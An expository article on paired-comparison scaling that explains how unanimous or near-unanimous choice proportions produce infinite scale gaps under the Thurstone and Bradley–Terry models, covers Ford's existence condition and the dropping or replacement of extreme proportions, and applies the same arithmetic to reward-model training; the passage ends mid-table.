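# Extreme proportions in paired-comparison scaling and reward learning

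## How choice frequencies become distances on a scale

Paired-comparison scaling is a family of statistical methods for placing options on a numerical scale when no instrument can measure them. Judges compare two options at a time and pick the one that is heavier, tastier or better written, and an analyst converts the frequencies of their choices into distances on the scale. Psychologists worked out much of the method in the 1920s. Food technologists, market researchers and chess raters later adopted it, and developers of language models now use much the same arithmetic to train their systems on human preferences. All of them run into trouble when everyone picks the same option, because the standard formulas then return an infinite distance.

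In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone supposed that 90 per cent of judges call crime A worse than crime B, and 55 per cent call B worse than crime C. A and B must then lie further apart on a scale of seriousness than B and C, because the judges nearly agree about A and B but are almost evenly split over B and C. Thurstone then had 266 University of Chicago students compare 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, in all 171 possible pairs. They underlined the more serious offence in each pair, guessing if they had to. A choice proportion is the share of comparisons in which people chose a given option. For forgery against bootlegging, it was 75.4 per cent.

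### Thurstone's model

A choice frequency of 90 per cent implies a greater distance than one of 55 per cent, but working out how much greater requires a theory of why judges disagree. The theory Thurstone set out the same year in *Psychophysical Analysis* starts with a single observer who judges the same options repeatedly. The observer's sense of how good a handwriting specimen is, its felt value, varies from one judgement to the next, usually in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Its average felt value is the specimen's place on the scale. When comparing two specimens, the observer picks the one with the higher felt value at that moment. This is usually the specimen with the higher average, but sometimes the better specimen looks enough worse than usual, and the poorer one enough better, that the observer picks the poorer one.

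Subtract one felt value from the other and the difference also varies normally. Its mean is the gap between the two options, that is, the difference between their scale values. Its standard deviation measures the choice noise, the variability that makes a chooser sometimes pick the option with the lower value. The observer picks the better option whenever the difference comes out positive, so the probability of that choice depends only on the gap divided by the noise:

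p = Φ(gap / noise)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which is S-shaped and equals one half where the gap is zero. A curve that converts a gap into a choice probability is called a link function. Inverting Φ lets us convert a choice proportion p into a gap: gap = noise × z(p), where z(p) is the point below which a share p of a normal distribution lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean.

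Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, gave the equation its name and wrote out the noise in full. If the felt values of two options have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation r, the noise is √(s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂). Each pair of options supplies one proportion, and if each pair also has a correlation of its own there are always more unknowns than equations, so something has to give. Thurstone listed five "cases" in order of how much they assume. The most popular is the last, Case V, in which every option has the same spread and the felt values are uncorrelated. The noise is then the same for every pair, and with that noise as the unit of measurement the law shrinks to

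gap = z(p)

Thurstone's own version uses the spread of a single option as the unit, which multiplies every gap by √2 and changes nothing else. Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, later showed that the correlations need only be equal, not necessarily zero. In the opening example, Case V puts A and B 1.28 units apart and B and C 0.13 units apart, so the first gap is roughly ten times the second.

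Equal noise is a substantial assumption. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone constructed a counterexample from three specimens of handwriting, with B harder to judge than A and C harder than B. Judges prefer B to A 71 per cent of the time and C to B 71 per cent of the time, yet the gap from B to C is one and a half times the gap from A to B. Noise also differs between offences in the crime data. The scale places seduction at 2.273 and forgery at 1.562. If noise were equal throughout, that gap of 0.711 would mean that 76 per cent of the students considered seduction worse. Thurstone then estimated a separate spread for each offence, 0.438 for seduction and 0.613 for forgery. These combine to a noise of 0.753, which raises the prediction to 83 per cent, close to the observed 82 per cent. For a few other pairs, the predictions missed by 8 or 9 points.

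### The Bradley–Terry model

The other standard model is about as old. Ernst Zermelo devised it in the late 1920s for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. Each option i has a positive strength πᵢ, and the probability of choosing i over j is i's share of the two strengths, πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). The odds p/(1 − p) then equal πᵢ/πⱼ. Taking natural logarithms turns that ratio into a difference, so if the scale value of an option is the logarithm of its strength,

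gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is the logit of p. The model has the same form as Thurstone's Case V, but with a logistic curve as the link function instead of a normal one. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, likened the choice between the two curves to the choice between logits and probits in biological assay, meaning that it hardly matters for most data. Hamilton and colleagues agree that the fitted results are usually very similar. The two crime gaps become 2.20 and 0.20, a ratio of eleven, compared with ten under Case V. Both gaps are larger than under Case V because the standard logistic curve is wider, with a standard deviation of about 1.81, compared with 1 for the normal curve.

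### Where zero is, and what the unit is

Adding 5 to every scale value changes neither the gaps between values nor the predicted proportions, so the analyst can choose where to put the zero. Thurstone put it at vagrancy, the offence that the students judged least serious, but this does not mean that they thought vagrancy was harmless. Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two people can give identical answers even if one likes every option and the other dislikes them all.

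Distances on the scale are measured in units of choice noise, the spread of the judgements, because Thurstone could find no other absolute unit for a psychological scale. A gap of 1.28 in the crime example means 1.28 standard deviations of the judges' variability and does not correspond to any fixed quantity of wrongdoing. *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) compares such a scale to Fahrenheit and Celsius, where one difference can be twice another but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

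### Gaps add along a chain

Since the options sit on a line, the gap from A to C equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. In the Bradley–Terry model, adding gaps means multiplying odds. If people choose A over B at 2 to 1 and B over C at 3 to 1, they should choose A over C at 6 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues show the converse, that the Bradley–Terry model follows from requiring odds to multiply along every chain.

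Real choices come close to this but seldom match it exactly. Cattelan gives data from 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics who compared six European business schools in pairs and said where they would rather spend a semester abroad. Three of the schools form a chain. The figures below leave out the 19 to 30 students per pair who had no preference.

| Comparison | Choices | Choice proportion | z(p) | Logit |
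|---|---|---|---|---|
| London over Paris | 186 to 91 | 67.1% | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Paris over Stockholm | 203 to 70 | 74.4% | 0.65 | 1.06 |
| London over Stockholm, from the sum of the two gaps | | 86.4% (normal), 85.6% (logistic) | 1.10 | 1.78 |
| London over Stockholm, as students chose | 250 to 34 | 88.0% | 1.18 | 2.00 |

Both models predict the London–Stockholm result to within about two and a half points without using it, and sampling could explain an error that small. A scale is useful because, for six schools, the five gaps between neighbours imply all fifteen proportions. However, an error in any gap also affects the prediction for the schools at the two ends of the chain.

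### Fitting a whole set of pairs

When the direct and indirect gaps disagree, Thurstone's method averages them. It converts every proportion to a z-value and gives each option the mean of its z-values against all the options, counting zero for itself. London's z-values are 0.44 and 1.18, which with the zero average 0.54; Paris comes to 0.07 and Stockholm to −0.61. The fitted London–Stockholm gap is 1.15, a little less than the direct comparison gave and a little more than the chain did. Mosteller proved that this procedure is a least-squares fit, meaning that no other set of positions gives gaps with a smaller sum of squared differences from the pairwise z-values. The fitted order of two options can differ from the result of their direct comparison. In the crime study, 56 per cent of students rated homicide worse than rape, yet rape finished higher on the scale because of how the two compared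 with the other seventeen offences. Plain averaging also gives every proportion equal weight, although Thurstone noted that proportions far from one half determine their gaps less precisely. He worked out weights to correct for this.

Maximum likelihood works from the counts. For any proposed set of scale values, the model gives a probability for every recorded choice, and the product of those probabilities is the likelihood. The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of values that makes this product largest, where a finite one exists. With only two options, the estimated distance between them is z(p) in the normal case, as Tsukida and Gupta show, and the logit in the logistic case. With more options, a computer has to search for the estimate. Bradley works through 372 judgements from a taste test of four versions of a product. Tasters preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons,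 and the fitted strengths, 0.519 for version 2 and 0.108 for version 1, predict 116. Nobody compared versions 3 and 4, but their results against versions 1 and 2 let the model predict that tasters would choose version 3 over version 4 about 62 per cent of the time.

### One person many times, or many people once

Thurstone derived the law for one observer whose felt values fluctuate from occasion to occasion, but the crime data came from 266 people who each judged every pair once. To apply the law to a group, Thurstone assumed that opinions across the group are normally distributed, as one person's judgements are over time, and admitted that this was "a weak point in the argument". This assumption extends the law from Case I to Case II, a step Thurstone thought safe as long as the group is not "split in some curious way".

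The choice noise of a pooled scale comes partly from disagreement between people, which is different from one person's wavering. Bradley reports a small trial in which two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. One taster chose the first diet once in ten comparisons and each of the others seven times. The second taster chose the first diet seven times, the second five times and the third three times. Pooling the results gives the diets strengths of 0.25, 0.43 and 0.33, which puts the first diet last even though one of the two tasters liked it best.

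Pooling choices from different people can also distort the estimated distances. Suppose the gap between two options is 3 for one person and 0 for another. Under the Bradley–Terry model they choose the first option 95.3 and 50 per cent of the time, so the pooled proportion is 72.6 per cent. Its logit is 0.98, below the average gap of 1.5. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a case in which no scale fits the pooled choices, even though each person's own choices may fit one. Two-thirds of pooled choices favour option 1 over 2, two-thirds favour 2 over 3, and two-thirds favour 3 over 1. Each proportion implies a gap of ln 2, so the three gaps sum to 3 ln 2, or 2.08, but gaps round a closed loop must sum to zero on any scale.

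A pooled scale is also specific to the group whose judgments produced it. *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited* (Stone, 2000) repeated Thurstone's 171 paired comparisons with 260 college students about seventy years later. Stone found the similarity between the two scales remarkable, but their values correlated at 0.51, so either set accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in the other.

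### Reward models

A reward model is a neural network that gives each response from a language model a number, called its reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model on their choices to give preferred responses higher rewards. They then train the language model to produce responses that earn a high reward. To build a reward model, developers usually start with an existing language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

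Training needs a loss, a quantity that measures how badly the network's rewards fit the recorded choices. Lambert derives it from the Bradley–Terry model by writing each response's strength as e raised to the power of its reward. The probability that a judge picks the response that the judge did in fact pick is then

e^(reward of chosen) / (e^(reward of chosen) + e^(reward of rejected))

Divide top and bottom by e^(reward of chosen) and this becomes σ(reward of chosen − reward of rejected), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve. The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of one such factor for each comparison. Maximizing a product is the same as minimizing the sum of the negative logarithms of its factors, so each comparison contributes

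loss = −ln σ(reward of chosen − reward of rejected)

This is the standard reward-model loss, the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response's reward is higher by 1, and 1.31 when it is lower by 1. Suppose ten people compare the same two responses and seven choose the first. The total loss over the ten choices is smallest when the first response's reward is higher by ln(7/3), or 0.85. This is the logit of 0.7, the same gap that the Bradley–Terry formula gives.

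The scale's other properties carry over to reward models. Adding a constant to every reward changes no prediction, and the noise serves as the unit, which Dong and colleagues make explicit by setting its scale to 1. The judgments also come from many annotators, so the same considerations about pooling apply. But the scale values are obtained differently. Bradley's taste test had one adjustable strength for each version of the product, whereas a reward model computes every reward from the text of the prompt and response with one shared set of weights. Fitting a single comparison therefore also changes the rewards of responses that nobody has judged.

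## Why a unanimous result gives an infinite gap

Suppose five judges compare A with B and all five choose A. If p is the probability that a judge chooses A, the probability of this result is p⁵, which is 0.59 when p is 0.9, 0.95 when p is 0.99 and 1 when p is 1. Any smaller p makes the result less probable, so the maximum likelihood estimate of p is 1. The normal and logistic curves approach 1 without reaching it, so no finite gap corresponds to a probability of 1, and the estimated gap is infinite. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) uses the same example, with games instead of judgments. Glickman accepts the infinite estimate as a faithful summary of the likelihood but calls it "rarely a satisfactory prediction", since B might still win the next game.

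A pair is unanimous if judges chose the same option in every recorded comparison. If judges chose A n times and never chose B, the likelihood is pⁿ, where p is the probability of choosing A. This is largest at p = 1 for any n, so the estimated gap is infinite whether there was one judgment or a thousand.

A computer program may report a finite gap even when the estimate is infinite. Under the Bradley–Terry model, ten choices out of ten have a probability of 0.04 if the gap is 1, 0.62 if it is 3, 0.94 if it is 5 and 0.9995 if it is 10. The likelihood never stops rising, but it is almost flat beyond a gap of about 5, and a fitting program stops once the gains fall below a preset threshold. Newton's method, a standard fitting algorithm, soon adds almost exactly 1 to the gap at every step. Starting from zero, it stops at 17.2 if the threshold is a gain of one millionth in the log-likelihood and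 at 24.2 if it is one billionth, so the reported gap depends on the stopping rule. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, a paper on the same kind of regression in medicine, warns that estimates from such data can vary considerably between programs for this reason. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) says that when a program runs out of iterations, the usual cause is that some of the estimates do not exist.

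### Near-unanimous results

The problem begins well before the result is unanimous. The table shows how the gap grows as the weaker option wins less often. The last column gives the standard error of the logit (the typical size of its sampling error) after 1,000 comparisons of a pair.

| Choice proportion | Losses in 1,000 | z(p) | Logit | Standard error of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 1.28 | 2.20 | 0.11 |
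| 97% | 30 | 1.88 | 3.48 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 10 | 2.33 | 4.60 | 0.32 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 3.09 | 6.91 | 1.00 |

A rise from 50 to 59 per cent adds 0.36 logits to the gap, while a rise from 90 to 99 per cent adds 2.40. Near 100 per cent, the logit grows by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) each time the losses fall tenfold, and it grows without limit. The choice of link function hardly matters for moderate proportions, but it matters near 100 per cent. The gap at 99.9 per cent is 3.1 times the gap at 90 per cent on the logistic curve but only 2.4 times on the normal curve.

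The standard errors come from an approximate formula for the variance of an estimated logit, 1/(np(1 − p)). When p is close to 1, np(1 − p) is nearly the number of losses, so the precision of the estimate depends on how often the weaker option won and very little on how many comparisons the judges made. By this formula, a thousand comparisons with one loss give no more precise an estimate of the gap than four comparisons split two and two. The approximation is poor when losses are so few, but the logit itself is also unstable. It is 6.21 with two losses in 1,000, 6.91 with one, and infinite with none. An extreme proportion is a choice proportion of 0 or 1, or one so close to either that a few judgments would greatly change the estimated distance.

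### What unanimity does establish

A unanimous record still rules out small gaps. If p were 0.74, ten choices out of ten would happen only 5 per cent of the time, and less often for any smaller p. For n unanimous choices, setting pⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a one-sided 95 per cent lower bound of 0.05^(1/n).

| Unanimous comparisons | Lower bound on p | Lower bound on gap (logits) |
|---|---|---|
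| 4 | 0.47 | −0.11 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 3.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 5.81 |

At this level of confidence, four wins out of four are not enough to show that A is better, but five out of five are just enough, even though the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap is infinite in both cases.

There is no matching upper bound, because every increase in the gap makes the record more probable. The lower bound depends only on the number of comparisons, n, and is close to ln(n/3) when n is large. Suppose A beats B in 10 comparisons out of 10 and beats C in 100 out of 100. The lower bounds are 1.05 and 3.49. The second is higher only because the judges compared A with C more often, so the difference is no reason to think that C is worse than B.

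### Ford's condition

With three or more options, a unanimous pair need not produce an infinite gap, because results against other options can keep it finite. Thurstone's averaging method still gives an infinite result, since a single infinite z-value makes the whole average infinite. Maximum likelihood can give finite estimates under a condition Lester Ford stated in 1957. However the options are divided into two non-empty groups, at least one option in each group must have beaten an option in the other. If this holds, the Bradley–Terry model has exactly one set of finite estimates (once the analyst has fixed the zero), and if it fails, there is none. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to check, which is that any option can be reached from any other by steps that each go from a winner to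 an option it has beaten. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) puts this in terms of graph theory, as the requirement that the network of wins be strongly connected. Glickman notes that Thurstone's model has an analogous condition.

The condition is necessary because no finite scale values maximize the likelihood when a group of options has beaten some of the outsiders and never lost to any of them. Adding 1 to the value of every option in the group raises each of them by 1 relative to every outsider, but leaves gaps within the group and among the outsiders unchanged. Since the group won every comparison with outsiders, each of those results becomes more probable and the likelihood goes up. The same shift improves any finite set of values. Statisticians call this pattern of results separation.

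If the condition holds, this cannot happen. Stretching any gap without limit eventually splits the options into a high group and a low group that are very far apart. But some option in the low group has beaten one in the high group, and the model now gives that result a probability close to zero. The likelihood is a product of such probabilities, so one such result is enough to push it toward zero and keep the fitted gap finite.

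### Three options and one upset

Suppose A beats B 10–0, A beats C 9–1 and B beats C 6–4. The result between A and B is unanimous, but the condition still holds because C has beaten A and B has beaten C. At the maximum of the likelihood, each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number, as Butler and Whelan set out. The gaps that reproduce the actual totals of 19 wins for A, 6 for B and 5 for C are 2.86 logits from A to B, 3.04 from A to C and 0.18 from B to C. With these gaps, A beats B 94.6 per cent of the time and C 95.4 per cent of the time, so its expected wins are 9.46 against B and 9.54 against C. The fitted model therefore splits A's one loss almost evenly between B and C, although A lost only to C.

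Changing only C's results against A changes the gap between A and B a great deal:

| A against C | Gap A–B | Gap A–C | Gap B–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–2 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 2.86 | 3.04 | 0.18 |
| 10–0 | infinite | infinite | 0.41 |

A beats B 10–0 in every row, but the estimated distance between them goes from 2.20 to infinity because of two judgments about a different pair. When A is undefeated, only the gap between B and C stays finite, and it equals the logit of their 6–4 record.

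This example contradicts a claim in Tsukida and Gupta's tutorial. They recommend maximum likelihood for more than two options partly because they think it avoids the problem of proportions of 0 and 1. They argue that the method never converts a proportion into a z-value, and that the other terms in the likelihood keep the scale values finite. The first point is correct, and it explains why maximum likelihood works in the 9–1 case where averaging fails. The second holds only if Ford's condition does. When A has won all twenty of its comparisons, every term that involves A increases with A's value, and no other term depends on that value, so the estimate is infinite. Tsukida and Gupta acknowledge the infinite estimate for two options, but adding a third does not by itself remove it. Maximum likelihood did well in their simulations with ten options, where 25 people judged every pair. With that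 many comparisons, each option will usually lose at least once to a close rival unless the options lie very far apart, but this is less certain in sparser studies.

### Which gaps stay finite

Ernst Zermelo had proved more than Ford almost thirty years earlier. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* describes Ford's article as rediscovering part of Zermelo's results, apparently without knowledge of them. In his chess paper, which his *Collected Works* (2013) reprints with an English translation, Zermelo complained that ranking players by their number of wins favours mediocrity. If a master and n beginners all play one another once, and the master wins every game, the master has n wins and the beginners average (n − 1)/2 each. With many beginners, the master's score is only about twice theirs, however large the difference in skill. Maximum likelihood, by contrast, puts the unbeaten master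 infinitely far ahead. Zermelo discussed the opposite case, in which the only player to lose every game receives a strength of exactly zero. He considered this only superficially paradoxical, since no player, however weak, could have done worse.

Zermelo also covered tournaments that fail the condition. Any tournament splits in exactly one way into "prime tournaments", groups of one or more players that satisfy the condition internally. Ratings inside each group are finite. If one group has beaten another and never lost to it, the winning group's players are rated infinitely stronger. Two groups may be incomparable, for instance if both lost to a third group and never played each other.

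Butler and Whelan turned this into a routine for any set of results. For each pair of options i and j, the analyst looks for a chain of wins from i to j, such as i beating k and k beating j, and for another from j to i.

| Chains of wins | Fitted probability that i beats j | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| In both directions | Between 0 and 1 | Finite |
| From i to j only | 1 | Infinite |
| In neither direction | Anything from 0 to 1 | Undetermined |

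A gap is undetermined, rather than infinite, when the results give no evidence about which of i and j is better. This can happen only if nobody compared the two directly. After sorting the pairs, the analyst drops the comparisons whose outcomes have a fitted probability of 1 and estimates the finite gaps from the rest.

One of their examples has four teams. Teams a and b play twice and win once each, as do c and d, and then a beats c in the only game between the two pairs. Every team has won and lost a game, so a quick look at the table of wins and losses would not reveal a problem. But neither a nor b has lost to c or d, so the model predicts that b will beat d with probability 1, based only on a's win over c, even though b and d have never played each other.

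Extending the model can make the problem worse. The home team won four of those five games. If the analyst adds a parameter for home advantage, the fitted probability of each of the five results becomes 1, including a's away win over c. The same problem arises in food tasting when the model allows for an advantage to the sample tasted first. Butler and Whelan suggest ranking the teams in such cases by their average predicted probability of beating each of the others, counting undetermined probabilities as one half. Without the home advantage, this gives 0.833 for a and b and 0.167 for c and d. These averages rank the teams but do not show the size of the gap, because a team infinitely stronger than every rival scores 1 and a team with a large finite lead scores almost 1.

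### Too few comparisons, or no upsets to find

An extreme proportion can come from a short record or from a true choice probability of 1 or nearly 1. *Bring More Data!* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze, 2019) draws this distinction for medical studies, where infinite estimates arise in the same way. It concentrates on short records, a problem that more data can in principle solve. In one study of bowel preparation before colonoscopy, the procedure succeeded for every patient in the smallest of four treatment groups, so the estimated effect was infinite. When the study had grown from 4,132 patients to 5,000, that group included one failure and the estimate was finite. In another study, none of 17 seed-eating birds had intestinal parasites, but after further sampling 2 out of 30 did. This is consistent with the lower-bound calculation, which shows that 17 clean birds out of 17 are compatible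 with an infection rate of up to 16 per cent.

Chance produces unanimous pairs quite often. If the true probability of choosing A is 0.9, ten comparisons come out unanimous 35 per cent of the time. With one comparison per pair, as is common in the data for reward models, every pair is unanimous whatever the probability. Chance also quite often produces separation across several options. If the finite gaps fitted to the 9–1 example above were exactly right and new judges repeated the study, A would go undefeated 36 per cent of the time, and its estimated value would then be infinite.

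The amount of data needed to make the estimated gap finite depends on the true gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first upset takes 1 + e^gap comparisons on average, which is 10 for a gap of 2.2, 1,000 for a gap of 6.9 and about 22,000 for a gap of 10. Šinkovec and colleagues simulated adding observations until separation disappeared. In their worst scenario, the average sample grew to 11.8 times its original size. Where separation was common, stopping as soon as it disappeared also tended to bias the estimates towards zero. They advise against collecting more data just to remove separation and prefer to add a penalty to the likelihood.

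Bong and Rinaldo bound the probability, before any comparisons are made, that Ford's condition will fail. Earlier theory mostly assumed that choice probabilities stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. They drop this assumption because it is unrealistic in settings such as a large online game, where the best players are vastly better than the worst. Each comparison contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p), which also appears in the variance formula, so a comparison that A wins 99 per cent of the time carries about one twenty-fifth of the information of an even one. Their theorem combines these contributions into an eigenvalue that measures how well the comparisons connect the options at the weakest point. If this eigenvalue is at least 2 ln(d)/n, for d options and n comparisons in total, the condition fails with probability at most 2/√d. This bound is 2 per cent for 10,000 options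 and 20 per cent for 100, but for four or fewer it is at least 100 per cent and so guarantees nothing.

When every pair meets the same fixed number of times, the result allows the odds of the best option beating the worst to grow with the number of options, d, as long as they grow more slowly than d/ln(d). This makes sense because the best option in a larger set faces more opponents and has more chances to lose at least once. Many individual pairs can then have unanimous results without making any estimate infinite.

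If the true probability is 1, collecting more data will not give a finite estimate. Someone who lifts a one-kilogram weight and a ten-kilogram weight will pick out the heavier one every time, and a thousand more trials will not produce the one wrong answer that a finite estimate requires. They will only raise the lower bound on the gap, which then depends only on the number of trials. A unanimous record is also not enough to distinguish a probability of 1 from one very close to it. If the true probability were 0.9999, a run of 1,000 unanimous choices would still happen 90 per cent of the time. The corresponding gap is 9.2 logits, whereas at a probability of exactly 1 it is infinite.

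## Dropping, replacing and bridging extreme proportions

Before fitting, an analyst who needs finite distances can drop the unanimous pairs, replace their proportions of 0 and 1 with less extreme values, or ask the judges to compare additional options that lie between the original ones. Thurstone was already dropping such pairs within a year of publishing his law.

### Leaving extreme proportions out

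Thurstone (1928), in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, asked 239 Chicago undergraduates which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, for all 210 pairs of 21 nationalities and races. Before calculating any distances, he discarded every proportion above .97 or below .03 as unreliable. Proportions become unreliable well before they reach 1. With 239 judges, the standard error of z(p) is about twice as large at .97 as at .50, and three times as large at .99. Weighting each proportion by its precision would have dealt with the unreliability, but he found the weights awkward to compute by hand.

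He then ranked the nationalities by their total proportions and calculated distances only between neighbours in the ranking, because so many of the proportions for distant nationalities would be 0 or 100 per cent. For Germans and Swedes, each third nationality gives one estimate of the gap, which is the z-value of Germans against it minus the z-value of Swedes against it. Sixteen of these estimates remained after the cut, and their average was 0.35 in Thurstone's unit. He added up twenty such gaps to make the scale.

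Thurstone tested the scale by using it to predict all 210 proportions. The average error was .03, not much more than the .019 difference between the students' first and second answers to 21 repeated pairs. This is good evidence for the moderate gaps but weak evidence for the large ones. A gap of 2.5 units of choice noise predicts 99.4 per cent and a gap of 3.5 predicts 99.98 per cent, so an error of a whole unit would barely change the predicted proportion. The largest average error for any group was .06, for Jews. Fifteen per cent of the students were Jewish and prejudice was common among the rest, so Thurstone suspected that opinions of Jews varied more than opinions of other groups, or even split into two clusters.

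He also considered fitting every usable proportion at once by least squares, but that meant solving twenty equations in twenty unknowns, which he called "not feasible". Harold Gulliksen made it practical. Gulliksen (1955), in *A Least Squares Solution for Paired Comparisons with Incomplete Data*, promised a rapid procedure that would work even when options covered a wide range and many judgments were 100 per cent against 0. The method looks for the scale values whose gaps come closest to the observed z-values, adding up squared errors over the retained pairs only. If option i has nᵢ retained pairs, xᵢ is its scale value and dᵢⱼ is the observed gap from i to j, the solution satisfies

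nᵢ · xᵢ = sum over retained pairs of (xⱼ + dᵢⱼ)

The method places option i at the average of the positions implied by its retained opponents. When no cells are missing, this reduces to the averaging method that Mosteller analysed.

Kaiser and Serlin (1978), in *Contributions to the Method of Paired Comparisons*, proved that with cells missing, the equations have a unique solution (once the zero is fixed) if and only if a chain of retained pairs connects every option to every other. For n options, n − 1 pairs can be enough. They also proposed a measure of fit, r², the share of the squared observed gaps that the scale reproduces, but warned against treating it as a measure of stability. If only n − 1 pairs connect the options, the scale reproduces every observed gap and r² is 1. Their example rated twelve American football teams from 24 games. Adding a thirteenth team that had played once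 would have raised r² from 0.57 to 0.58, although that team's rating would be unreliable. Dropping more cells can therefore raise r² while making the scale less reliable.

Trynes (1993), in *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons*, shows how little evidence can remain when unanimous pairs are dropped. Seventy-eight New Zealand students and army personnel compared ten crimes. After Trynes excluded one inconsistent respondent, 16 of the 45 pairs were unanimous. Trynes left those cells blank and used Edwards's 1957 procedure, which averages differences between neighbouring crimes much as Thurstone's did. All 77 remaining respondents put murder above eight of the other nine crimes, so its position depends entirely on its comparison with the ninth, rape, which 70 of them considered less serious. The formula averages two differences to get the distance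 between murder and rape, but both come from that same proportion. The other 616 judgments about murder have no effect on this distance. For female students, no row of the table had usable figures for both theft and burglary, so the scale had to stop at theft.

Trynes was suspicious of earlier crime studies that had no blank cells. In a 1967 study by Coombs, 2 per cent of students apparently rated receiving stolen goods as more serious than murder. If those students underlined the wrong word by mistake, their errors were the only reason the distance between the two crimes was finite.

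The usual objection to dropping is that it discards the clearest judgments in the data. Tsukida and Gupta call it "too heavy-handed", since a unanimous result is good evidence of a strong preference. In the three-option example, A beats B 10–0, A beats C 9–1 and B beats C 6–4. Without the first pair, the estimated gap from A to B is the A–C logit minus the B–C logit, 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.79, whereas maximum likelihood on the full record gave 2.86. A gap of 1.79 implies that A beats B 86 per cent of the time, and at that rate A would win all ten comparisons about one time in five. A more serious problem is that the estimate would still be 1.79 if B had won all ten.

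Dropping also has limited use as a cure for infinite estimates. If each retained pair has at least one win each way and the retained pairs connect all the options, the full table satisfies Ford's condition, so maximum likelihood gives finite values without dropping anything. Maximum likelihood can also give finite values where dropping fails. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, maximum likelihood rates all three as equal, but the dropping rule leaves no data.

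Dropping unanimous pairs also creates a selection effect. If ten judges compare a pair whose true choice probability is 90 per cent, the preferred option wins 9 times on average, but only 8.5 times when unanimous results are excluded. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, saw this effect in 1,000 simulated experiments on six options, spaced so that 91 per cent of observers would prefer each to the next. Removing the unanimous pairs made the scale too short on average, while keeping them and fitting by maximum likelihood made it too long, because unanimous pairs set no upper limit on the distance between two options.

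### Replacing 0 and 1

The most common replacement rule changes a proportion of 0 to 1/(2n) and a proportion of 1 to 1 − 1/(2n), where n is the number of judgments. This moves half a win from the winner to the loser, so a 10–0 record becomes 9.5–0.5 and the gap becomes ln(19), or 2.94 logits. Moving a whole win would make a 10–0 record indistinguishable from a real 9–1 record.

Tsukida and Gupta's tutorial is inconsistent here. The text gives the replacement values as 1/n and 1 − 1/n, but the formula printed directly below changes a count of 0 to one half, which gives 1/(2n). A reader who follows the text gets much smaller gaps:

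| Unanimous judgments | 1/(2n) rule, logits | 1/(2n) rule, z(p) | 1/n rule, logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 2.94 | 1.64 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 5.29 | 2.58 | 4.60 |
| 1,000 | 7.60 | 3.29 | 6.91 |

None of the values in the table depend on the options being compared. Under the 1/(2n) rule, the gap for a unanimous pair is ln(2n − 1), so it grows by about 0.7 each time the number of judges doubles. If five people compare A with B, a hundred compare A with C, and everyone chooses A, the rule puts C more than twice as far from A as B is. Using the same n for every pair avoids that distortion, but then all unanimous pairs get the same gap, however much their true gaps differ. Some analysts instead cap the distances, for example at ±3, but Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk point out that this also biases the estimates.

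Psychologists who study perception have the same trouble with observers who make no mistakes. In a yes/no detection task, an observer says on each trial whether a signal was present. The hit rate H is the share of signal trials on which the observer says yes, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of no-signal trials on which the observer says yes. The standard index of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), which is infinite if H is 1 or F is 0. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values of d′* (Hautus, 1995) used simulations to compare the 1/(2n) rule, which changes only the extreme proportions, with the log-linear rule, which adds one half to all four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections) whether or not any of them is zero.

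Both rules produced substantial errors. For an observer with a true d′ of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 95 per cent, the 1/(2n) rule gave an average d′ of 0.56 from 100 trials. The true hit rate was 99.6 per cent, so most simulated observers had an observed hit rate of 100 per cent, which the rule lowered too far. With 400 trials the average rose to 0.95. For a true d′ of 3 and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the 1/(2n) rule gave 3.12 and the log-linear rule gave 2.98. Hautus preferred the log-linear rule because it was usually less biased and always underestimated d′, whereas the 1/(2n) rule could err in either direction.

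These figures do not carry over directly to paired comparisons, because d′ is a difference between two z-values and a gap comes from one. The binomial distribution gives the corresponding averages for a single pair judged ten times, in logits:

| True choice probability | True gap | Records that are unanimous | Average gap, unanimous records dropped | Average gap, 1/(2n) rule | Average gap, half added to both counts |
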